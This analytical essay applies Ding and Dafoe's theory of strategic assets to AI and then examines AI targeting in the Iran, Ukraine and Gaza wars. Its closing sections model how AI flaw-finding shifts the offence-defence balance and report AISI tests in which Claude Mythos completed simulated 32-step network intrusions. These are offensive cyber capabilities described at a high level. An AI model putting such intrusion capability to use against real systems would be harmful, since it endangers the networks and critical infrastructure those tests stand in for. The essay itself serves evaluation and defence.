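Ding and Dafoe do not count machine guns as strategic in their sense, even though the guns killed enormous numbers of soldiers in the First World War and no army could have done without them. An army that buys too few machine guns suffers the consequences itself, because it loses its own battles. Plenty of arms factories could also make them, so there was no externality for a government to correct.

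The British government had to step in anyway. Its infantry battalions went to war in 1914 with two machine guns each, and from 1915 a civilian minister, David Lloyd George, ordered many more than the War Office had planned. The generals had every incentive to buy enough machine guns but had underestimated their value. The formula accounts for bad incentives but not bad judgement, which is a serious gap for a technology as new as AI.

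Nuclear weapons have enormous strategic weight because hardly anything else changes so much what a state can threaten or what its rivals dare to do. Yet Ding and Dafoe's formula can give them a low strategic level. The formula estimates how much would go wrong if firms and armed services made the decisions without national leaders, not how much time those leaders spend on a technology. With nuclear weapons, leaders who answer for the whole nation already decide how many to build, so there is no private underinvestment for the state to correct.

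Strategic weight is the right measure for a general who wants to know which capabilities could decide a war, but a finance minister choosing where to intervene also has to consider whether someone else is already doing the job properly.

### How technologies gain and lose weight

Germany stopped depending on Chilean nitrate for arms production because chemists had a substitute. Steel became less strategic because more countries became able to make it. In the late nineteenth century only a few firms, such as Krupp in Germany, could make the best armour plate and heavy guns. Engineers later standardised the main processes, equipment makers sold complete mills, and newcomers such as South Korea became large producers. Warships still need steel, but few states could now cripple a rival by refusing to sell it. Ding and Dafoe contrast steel with supercomputers, which fewer industries needed but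 only a handful of firms knew how to build.

Supercomputers then became less distinctive as well. In the 1980s, American and Japanese companies designed special processors for them, and nuclear weapons laboratories were among the main customers. From the 1990s, engineers increasingly linked thousands of mass-produced processors instead. China's Tianhe-1A, the world's fastest computer in November 2010, used chips from Intel and Nvidia. Most of the strategic weight had moved from the machine to the chip. In 2015 the US government blocked sales of Intel processors to Chinese supercomputing centres. In 2016 the world's fastest computer was a new Chinese machine that ran on Chinese processors.

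Uranium lost strategic weight because people found more of it. In 1944, the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium and thorium ore around the world. One aim was to keep the ore from the Soviet Union, according to the Nuclear Museum. General Leslie Groves, who ran both the trust and the American bomb project, reported in a December 1945 letter (*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*) that the trust's members controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. By contrast, Soviet geologists had not located any promising deposits by the time Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Physics Today.

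The 97 per cent figure was a share of current output and a poor guide to how much ore lay in the ground. Few people had looked for uranium before 1940, because it had few uses. Groves's letter listed large lower-grade deposits in South Africa and Sweden that companies could soon develop. The Swedish deposits, which made up 40 per cent of this lower-grade tonnage, lay outside the trust's control. The Soviet Union later mined uranium in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, and it tested a bomb in August 1949.

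The belief that uranium was scarce outlasted the monopoly. According to Idaho National Laboratory, it still influenced governments and scientists after the war, when American engineers were planning a reactor to make plutonium from the part of uranium that does not readily split. Reactors and bombs need uranium as much as ever, but a state that wants to stop a rival from building a bomb now worries less about ore than about enrichment, which remains difficult.

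The strategic importance of integrated circuits, chips that combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon, has both risen and fallen. American missile and space programmes bought nearly all of the earliest ones in the 1960s, before civilian demand took over. In the 1980s Japanese firms won most of the market for memory chips, and the Pentagon feared depending on those firms for its weapons. From 1987 the US government helped fund Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. South Korean companies soon ended Japan's dominance. A Japanese embargo would then have done far less damage, even though the world was using more memory chips than ever.

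A technology can become more strategic when it gains a new complement, meaning something else that makes it more valuable. Nvidia originally sold its graphics processors mainly to people who played video games, and few defence ministries cared who bought them. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used two of these processors to train an image-recognition model that easily beat its competitors. Researchers elsewhere adopted the method, and this change in software made later versions of the processors the main hardware for AI.

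Plans for war can change an asset's strategic weight even if the technology and its suppliers stay the same. In August 1914, Britain let its firms keep exporting cotton, jute and steel to Germany. *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* (MIT Security Studies Program, 2026) explains that the British expected a short war, in which Germany would not have time to turn those materials into military strength. Once the war became one of attrition, the same exports became dangerous.

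*Trade in War* reports that Britain allowed trade in coal with the enemy during the first year of the First World War, when its own navy still needed coal, but banned it in the Second World War, after most of the major navies had switched to oil. If officials had judged coal only by its usefulness to a fleet, they would have done the reverse.

### What a score can and cannot do

A technology's strategic level can fall while its usefulness stays the same. Suppose one country can make an advanced chip and its rival cannot. An analyst scores the chip 0.9 for importance, 0.8 for externality (because the manufacturer wants to sell to everyone) and 0.8 for rivalry. Multiplied together, these give a strategic level of 0.58. The rival then learns to make an equivalent chip, so the first country can no longer gain much by withholding its own. The analyst cuts rivalry to 0.3, and the strategic level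 falls to 0.22, even though the chip works as well as before.

Scores like these can rank cases, but they do not measure how far apart they are. There is no unit of externality, so 0.58 does not mean that the chip was 2.6 times as strategic before the change. The ranking itself is reliable only when the gap is wide or one asset scores higher on every factor. If two assets score 0.30 and 0.27, a second analyst could reverse their order by making slightly different guesses.

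Economists have tried to replace the guesses with data. In *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, Alekseev and Lin (2025) calculate how heavily a government should tax exports of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. In their illustration, of every dollar of American chips sold to China, roughly 20 cents' worth ends up with the Chinese military and roughly 10 cents' worth returns to the United States in imported electronics. A tax therefore weakens China's armed forces but also makes electronics more expensive for Americans. The security part of the ideal tax depends on the difference between those two effects, divided by how easily Chinese buyers can switch to other chips.

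A simplified calculation shows how much substitution matters. If the two effects count equally, the difference is 0.10. Dividing it by 2, for buyers who find switching hard, gives 0.05, while dividing it by 5, for buyers who find switching easy, gives 0.02. The military uses the same number of chips in both cases. In the full model, the government also gives the military share more weight when it fears a war.

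Alekseev and Lin used American defence purchases to score goods from 0 to 1 for military use, taking account of each good's place in the supply chain and how hard it is to replace. When they checked the scores against official dual-use lists, the R² was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit, compared with 0.35 for the simple share of sales going to the military. This is good evidence that the officials who write the lists consider substitutes and supply chains, at least implicitly. It is much weaker evidence about which goods would decide a war, because the officials could be wrong.

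### The three logics applied to AI

Ding and Dafoe applied their theory to AI before ChatGPT was released, when no model could have found hundreds of flaws in a web browser. They divided the field into parts, which has proved more useful than asking whether AI as a whole is strategic.

The infrastructure logic suits AI in general because AI may be a general-purpose technology. A firm that trains its staff to use AI, or publishes a better method, keeps only part of the benefit, and the rest goes to other firms and eventually to the armed forces. The range of uses has supported this judgement so far. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* (2026) lists power grids, finance, healthcare, logistics and defence. How soon those uses will produce gains is disputed, since slow adoption delayed the gains from electricity.

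The dependency logic applies to chips, and the case for it has become stronger. In 2022, the US Commerce Department banned exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that the major powers now fight much of their technological rivalry through law. Their main case is advanced semiconductors, which they chose because AI and other key technologies run on them. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* estimates that Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. TSMC relies on ASML's lithography machines.

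Like the 97 per cent in Groves's letter, those shares measure only current output. How long a determined rival would need to find another source matters more. Chip suppliers are harder to replace than ore suppliers, because prospectors can find new ore in a few years, while a lithography machine depends on decades of accumulated skill. TSMC and ASML owe their position to the cumulative logic, and their customers depend on them as a result.

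A supplier may also encourage dependence deliberately. Ding and Dafoe describe this side of the dependency logic as a "poisoned chalice", in which a rival accepts attractive supplies and so never develops its own. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has similarly argued for selling chips to China because a ban pushes Chinese developers towards Chinese hardware. The argument holds only if being able to buy foreign chips would slow the rival's own efforts. A government that already expects to be cut off will probably buy the foreign chips and fund domestic ones as well.

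It is harder to say how far the cumulative logic applies to AI models. A company with a good model can earn money from it, buy more compute and use the model to help build the next one. But a competitor can close part of the gap by training its own model on the leader's answers (distillation). A competitor can learn much less about how a jet engine was made by examining one.

The biggest change since 2021 is that countries can now depend on the model itself, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed. Just Security calls the use or withholding of AI systems to influence another country "AI coercion", and argues that it is a greater strategic liability than dependence on oil or chips. That claim is too strong for most countries today, because they can still run important services without AI. But cutting off access to a model works faster than a blockade, and a country cannot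 stockpile answers to future questions the way Germany kept stocks of ball bearings. The nearest equivalent to a stockpile is a downloaded open-weight model running on chips that the user already owns.

### Where one asset ends and another begins

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that their scores depend on the level of aggregation, or how broadly an analyst defines the asset. Semiconductors are vital to every modern economy, but the category includes cheap toaster chips that many countries can make. Advanced AI processors matter to fewer industries and come from far fewer suppliers. A broader definition usually raises importance and lowers rivalry, so an analyst can change the result by redefining the asset.

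The Atlantic Council accepted this problem when it tested its own framework. Participants scored the strategic importance of five technologies from one to ten. The organisers deliberately chose technologies at different levels of detail, as in real policy discussions, so the list included both genomic sequencers and the entire Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to the internet). A 7 for one probably does not mean the same as a 7 for the other.

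A sensible rule is to define the asset as narrowly as the decision requires. A minister considering an export licence needs a score for a particular chip, while one setting a budget for technical colleges can think about AI in general. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* offers another partial remedy by separating a country's exposure to a supplier from the strategic importance of what it buys. Readers can then see which of the two produced an alarming result, which they couldn't do if the two were multiplied into a single score.

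The other objection is that the people who apply the label have reasons to overuse it. The published abstract of *The Logic of Strategic Assets* notes that being designated strategic "yields valuable resources and elevated attention", so companies and agencies have an incentive to call their own work strategic. Few officials get into trouble for adding an item to a list. The US government cited national security when it put tariffs on imported steel in 2018, although the Pentagon estimated that military needs took about 3 per cent of American steel production.

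Official lists of dual-use goods have grown. Alekseev and Lin count about 600 product categories that EU customs authorities linked to dual-use controls in the late 2000s, and 1,200 by 2023. The share of world trade in those categories rose from 25 to 45 per cent, although most of that trade is civilian. The update that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine added some air conditioners and refrigerators. The lists grew most sharply in 2015 and 2022, after Russian attacks on Ukraine, and a broken supply chain can reveal a weakness that nobody had noticed, so the growth need not be the result of lobbying. But a label that covers nearly half of world trade does little to help a minister with limited time decide what to prioritise.

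The "strategic" label is also easier to apply than to remove. During the Cold War, American officials kept paying for uranium that they wrongly believed was scarce. Power Magazine describes how their programme set off a mining rush in the Southwest, and how its collapse left unemployed miners, abandoned communities and heaps of radioactive waste.

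## What AI has changed in recent wars

Officials who call a technology strategic are mostly predicting what it would do in a war. With AI they also have some experience, because Ukraine, Russia, Israel and the United States have all used it in combat. But AI can do one part of a soldier's job very well without making much difference to the war.

There is good evidence that AI speeds up military tasks, much less evidence that it wins battles, and hardly any that it has achieved a political aim. Faster tasks alone cannot prove that AI has strategic weight. For example, if software lets an analyst find a missile launcher in two minutes instead of an hour, this helps to win the battle only if an aircraft can reach the launcher before it fires or moves, and if the enemy does not have plenty of others. It helps to achieve a political aim only if losing launchers makes the enemy government give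 way.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The best-known military AI system is the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find targets and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes how an operator uses it:

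1. Maven brings together data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. A human analyst checks the label.
4. The software ranks the aircraft and other weapons in the area by time to strike, distance and fuel.
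5. An officer chooses one and orders the strike in the same program.
6. Drones or satellites show the result.

Maven includes Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can ask the chatbot questions in ordinary English, and it can look for patterns in thousands of detections. Press coverage has often treated Claude and Maven as the same thing, but Defense One (2026) points out that Claude is only one part of the larger system.

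AI saves time mostly in gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting information and 3 per cent analysing it. If those figures are exact, software that did all the collecting would let the same people do about 33 times as much analysis (1 ÷ 0.03). Strikes would increase by much less, because aircraft, munitions and commanders' approval would soon limit them.

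In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison overstates Maven's effect, since an exercise is easier than a war and computers and communications had improved for twenty years, but those advantages are unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference in staff.

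The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since its early exercises, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how it performed in Iran.

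Armies clearly want Maven. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Palantir claims that the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025. The software is particularly useful to an alliance because it puts many countries' data on one map. These purchases show that military buyers expect Maven to help them, but no NATO campaign has yet tested whether it does.

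### Planning trials at Nellis

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of trials from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada that compared AI with human planners at writing courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from. After an early trial, an Air Force general told reporters that an algorithm had produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the algorithm's plans would not have worked, and some of its mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

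The software did better in a later trial. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that the software finished in under a minute and that 97 per cent of its solutions were viable, meaning they could work with the fuel and forces available. The human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their solutions were viable.

Richards and Arrington note that the vendor had already cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material for the software, and that the trial lasted only two weeks. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Viability is also a limited test, because a plan can suit the available fuel and aircraft and still be the one the enemy expects. The trial is strong evidence that software can draft plans quickly from well-prepared data, but it did not measure whether those plans would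 win.

### How long officers had to check a target

The United States and Israel began their air war on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. Al-Monitor cites 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, and Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, puts the average for the opening weeks at around 500. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a total of 13,000 targets within a month, or about 430 a day.

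The tenfold claim is doubtful if it refers to bombing as a whole. In roughly a month during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led coalition used about 29,200 bombs and missiles from the air without anything like Maven. Several weapons may hit one target, so the two totals are not directly comparable, but air forces could bomb on this scale before they had AI. Maven's main contribution was probably to let far fewer people prepare the strikes.

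Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes for each one (1,440 minutes ÷ 500). At the first day's rate, it would be less than 90 seconds. Both figures assume that a single team examines every target in turn, around the clock. At 500 targets a day, twenty teams working in parallel would have almost an hour for each. Planners had probably picked many of the early targets before the war, when they had more time to check them. The actual review time for individual strikes is unknown.

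The concern is still reasonable, because software can speed up the search for targets without speeding up the human check. Critics made this point at a hearing in Washington in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to Arquilla, the Air Force eventually wants to hit 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, even a hundred teams sharing the checks would have only six minutes per target.

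### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, beside a Revolutionary Guard base in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. A preliminary American assessment found the military at fault, according to an official cited in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States carried out the strike and committed a war crime (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds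 to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026). The Pentagon's investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November.

The mission found that the United States had not done "everything feasible" to verify the target. It judged that the failure went "beyond mere negligence", according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), published on the campaigning website Antiwar.com. The report also notes that civil society groups considered outdated intelligence the most likely explanation.

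Press investigations describe how the outdated information went uncorrected. The building had once belonged to the military site. Satellite pictures later showed new walls and a separate entrance, as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported, and public sources listed a school there. An analyst noted the change in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the one target planners used, according to The Decoder. Officers also received warnings that old Iranian targets "needed to be re-vetted", according to CNN reporting summarised in Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*.

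AI's role is much less clear. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that investigators examined whether AI models or other data software had caused the mistake, and that Claude does not directly create targets. Semafor's sources blamed people. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, concludes that Claude was unlikely to be the main cause. Arquilla blames both AI's use of old data and officers who did not take the time to check it, and O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes.

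No published finding shows that an AI model selected the school as a target. AI could still have contributed to the strike, either by passing on an old record with no warning or by helping planners fill a strike list faster than analysts could review it. Both are plausible, but only the unpublished files could confirm either. Human staff working from the same database could have made the same mistake.

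Better software might have prevented it. According to The Decoder, targeting experts suggest that software could automatically compare entries with services such as Google Maps and flag suspicious ones for a person to examine. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

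In Iran, AI was used mostly in headquarters, but in Ukraine it also steers weapons. A typical attack drone there is a small aircraft that a pilot flies by radio, using the view from its camera. Jammers often break the radio link just before the drone arrives. With AI guidance, the pilot marks a target while the link still works, and an image-recognition program on the drone then tracks the target and steers the last stretch without the pilot.

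Kateryna Bondar, a defence analyst in Washington, estimated in 2025 that AI guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the number of drones needed for each hit from about 6.7 to 1.3. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and its starting point may be too low. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, reported the same year that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's pilot-flown attack drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40 per cent succeeded. If the true starting point was 30 per cent, AI guidance multiplied hits by 2.5 instead of 5.

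Finding a target without a pilot's help is harder. A developer at the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center said that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because troops camouflage them (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). Both armies also put out decoys and hang nets over roads, and the nets stop drones steered by either a person or a program.

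Some drones now avoid jamming without AI by unwinding a very thin optical fibre as they fly. The fibre carries the picture and the pilot's commands, so the drone doesn't need radio. It limits the drone's range and can snag, but jammers cannot block its signal. Comparing AI-guided drones only with jammed radio drones therefore overstates the value of AI guidance to an army that has plenty of fibre.

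Drones have changed the fighting. Watling and Reynolds attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones, most of which people steered all the way to the target. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia on lorries and attacked several bomber bases. Its security service said that AI took over when a drone lost its signal. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around 10 of those. Surprise and smuggling probably mattered more than the AI.

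The case that AI has changed recent wars is even weaker at the political level. Russia also built AI-guided drones, so Ukraine's advantage over Russia grew less than its own drones improved. The front moved only slowly in 2025, even as both sides introduced new versions of their drones.

### Target recommendations in Gaza

Before the current Gaza war, Israel had already used AI to recommend targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of its armed forces, said in 2023 that a system introduced for the 2021 fighting had produced 100 targets a day. Analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Journalists later identified the system as the Gospel, which mainly recommends buildings.

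Less is certain about Lavender, an Israeli military system that reportedly recommends people as targets. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender rated people's likelihood of belonging to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000. According to the report, some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was male. They knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, which would be 3,700 people if the rate applied to the whole list. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

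Arquilla links the killing of tens of thousands of innocent people in Gaza to officers' habit of deferring to such recommendations. That may be part of the explanation, but the officers also told *+972* that commanders had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. An army with that rule would kill many civilians even if every name on its list were correct, and a faster supply of names would increase the number killed.

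Israel killed most of Hamas's senior commanders, with the help of informants, intercepted calls, heavy bombing and a ground invasion. It had also promised to destroy Hamas as a governing power, but Hamas still controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025.

### Did AI-aided air power fail in Iran?

The American military argues for AI mainly on the grounds of speed. In March, Cooper said AI tools helped commanders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials as saying that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. Supporters can also cite the first day, when strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Pentagon has since asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget. One speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor,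 argued that cutting the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

Arquilla argues that strategic air power, the attempt to defeat a country mainly by bombing it, failed again in Iran even with AI's help. Khamenei's son now leads the country. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that a ceasefire had broken down by 24 July. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers entering the Strait of Hormuz, which O'Connor describes as effectively blockaded. President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority target to prevent Iran from disrupting world trade, but the campaign had so far failed to do that.

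The two sides are mostly arguing about different things. Cooper's claim, which the number of strikes supports, is about how fast a headquarters works. Arquilla's is about whether the strikes achieved their purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the software largely did what its designers intended but that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

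The campaign also ran into diminishing returns. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly exhausted the target list. Software that finds targets faster helps little once the important ones are gone, and the harder task is then judging what would make Iran stop. Iran also needed only a small surviving force, because a few attacks on tankers are enough to keep most shipowners away.

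This disproves the claim that faster strikes make an enemy obsolete, but it does not show that AI was useless. American bombing also failed to bring victory in Vietnam, where the United States had overwhelming firepower and no AI, so the strategy may be at fault. We also can't observe the same war without Maven. It might have gone worse, or Washington might have been less confident and never started it.

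### What a good test would need

Every case so far has explanations that compete with AI, and each would need a different comparison to rule them out.

| Case | What else could explain the result | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on Iran | Control of the air, guided munitions, years of earlier intelligence work | Similar target lists that staffs prepare with and without Maven |
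| Drones in Ukraine | Pilot skill, better cameras, weaker jamming in some places | Random allocation of guided and unguided drones within one unit |
| Targeting in Gaza | Rules on civilian deaths, number of bombs, ground troops | AI-recommended and analyst-chosen targets under the same rules |
| Planning at Nellis | Data that the vendor had prepared, no opponent | Raw data and a team playing the enemy |

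A before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose two similar headquarters each destroy 40 per cent of the enemy's launchers in an exercise. The first then gets AI and reaches 60 per cent, while the second gets only better satellite pictures and reaches 50 per cent. If the first headquarters had the same pictures, AI accounts for 10 percentage points of its 20-point gain.

The same difficulty affects evidence of harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI reduced it. But in 2017, the year Project Maven began, the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI automatically protects civilians, but weaker evidence that AI caused the increase.

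Richards and Arrington propose that the Pentagon turn one headquarters into a testbed for staffs built around AI. They suspect that a smaller staff could move and hide more easily but would cope less well with losing a key officer or its network. A useful trial would need to cut the network and remove people partway through. It should also test the organisation as well as the software, because Black (2026) argues in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that AI's effect on the military balance also depends on culture and doctrine.

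Researchers could test AI's strategic effect by running many war games and giving AI to one side at random, while keeping aircraft, munitions and intelligence the same. They would have to set the political aim beforehand, such as reopening a strait within 60 days, and let the enemy adapt. They would also have to count wrongly chosen targets, so that a staff that chose targets recklessly would not appear efficient. If AI raised a side's chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent, about 40 games with AI and 40 without would probably reveal it. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent would take nearly 400 of each. Researchers should therefore be able to detect a decisive advantage fairly easily, but could miss a modest one for years. Games also may not show when real leaders would surrender, because players risk nothing by doing so and leaders may fight on despite heavy losses, as Iran's did after losing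 Khamenei.

The Pentagon could also use real operations to estimate how much difference the choice of language model makes. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a contract dispute with Anthropic, so Maven's language model will have to change while the maps, sensors and aircraft stay much the same. Central Command could record planning times and targeting errors before and after the switch and compare them.

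## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Ukraine gained less from AI-guided drones than their accuracy would suggest, because Russia built them too. But a technology that both sides have can still make attacks easier or harder. In 1914 all the main European armies had machine guns and barbed wire, which helped the defenders of a trench much more than the soldiers attacking it.

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million on forces to take territory that a defender holds with $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Each kind of attack has its own balance, so a country can be safe from invasion and still be vulnerable to hackers.

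### Why more spending can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a fixed ratio implicitly assumes the balance stays the same when both sides increase their spending in proportion. If $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million should be just enough to beat $2 million. But if a country can afford to wall off only half of its border, an attacker can go round the wall. If both sides double their budgets, the wall covers the whole border, and the attacker has to break through it. Germany exploited a gap like this in 1940. France had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

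Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that in many kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides will benefit attackers first, because they can concentrate on gaps in the defence, and defenders later, once they can cover nearly everything. AI counts as extra investment in this argument, because a tool that lets each researcher find twice as many software flaws has much the same effect as hiring twice as many researchers.

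Their main example from software is the zero-day, a flaw that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix it do not. Take a program with 100 flaws, and suppose that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker finds 100 × *p* flaws, and the defender misses each of those with probability 1 − *p*. The number that only the attacker finds is therefore:

*100 × p × (1 − p)*

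When both sides have poor tools and *p* is 0.1, the attacker finds 9 flaws that the defender misses. That number rises to 25 when *p* is 0.5, then falls to 9 at 0.9 and about 1 at 0.99. The attacker's position first gets much better and then much worse, even though both sides have equally good tools throughout.

The attacker also has to find more flaws as the defender improves. To get an average of one flaw that the defender missed, the attacker has to find 1.1 flaws if the defender finds 10 of the 100, 10 if the defender finds 90, and all 100 if the defender finds 99. Even at *p* = 0.99, there is a 63 per cent chance that the attacker has at least one flaw the defender missed. One serious flaw may be enough to make the program unsafe.

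Missile attacks on a ship do not follow this pattern, because more missiles get through as both sides add weapons in proportion. Suppose the ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, or 2.5 out of 10 and 25 out of 100, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors in the second case. To gain the advantage, the ship would have to fill the air with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think defensive drones might avoid this problem because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Cheaper drones on both sides will therefore probably help attackers first, and may never help defenders.

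### When finding a flaw does not fix it

In the flaw-finding example, defenders close every flaw they find. In practice, somebody has to write, test and release a patch, and users have to install it. If defenders fix only a share *f* of the flaws they find before the attacker strikes, the attacker can use 100 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*) flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | They fix 90% | They fix half | They fix none |
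|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 | 99 |

If defenders fix half of the flaws they find, better tools keep helping attackers, however good the tools become. The balance shifts towards defence only if defenders fix more than half. A country's ability to install patches may therefore matter more than its ability to find flaws.

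The last column describes a lot of old equipment, such as a factory controller whose manufacturer has closed or a home router that nobody updates. This is a large problem because AI can search such equipment for flaws too. In November, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reported on flaws in internet-connected devices and linked them to the continuing weakness of critical infrastructure.

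Developers also keep writing new code, which brings new flaws, but a company can search its code before releasing it. If a new version contains 20 flaws and the company finds and fixes 90 per cent of them, 2 remain, and an equally capable attacker will find 1.8 of those on average. If the company skips the search, the attacker can find 18.

Attackers and defenders often have unequal access to tools as well. If the attacker finds 90 per cent of flaws and the defender only 10 per cent, 81 per cent of flaws are known to the attacker alone. If they swap tools, that share falls to 1 per cent. This is a reason to let defenders use a new model first, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. This adaptation period, in which defenders can prepare before the capability is widely available, may be short. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that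 recent open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Two teams that use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, so assuming that the two sides search independently understates how well defenders do. If the defender finds 80 per cent of the flaws the attacker finds, an attacker at *p* = 0.5 is left with 10 usable flaws, instead of the 25 under independent search.

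Garfinkel and Dafoe cite older research by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that defenders gain little by looking for flaws because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. This holds in the flaw-finding example when tools are poor. At *p* = 0.1, the defender's search removes only 1 of the attacker's 10 flaws. With better tools, at *p* = 0.9, it removes 81 of 90.

The NSA reportedly uses Mythos for offensive operations, and Mozilla has used the same model to fix flaws in Firefox. This overlap could matter a great deal to the NSA, because any exploit it had built on one of those flaws would have stopped working on updated browsers. An intelligence service that relies on a widely used model should expect the flaws it keeps secret to be fixed sooner.

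### What the network tests measured

An attack on a company usually takes more than one flaw. The intruder has to explore the network, steal passwords and move between machines. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a test of the whole process on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, according to AISI. Mythos completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

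In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's test networks. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on an industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

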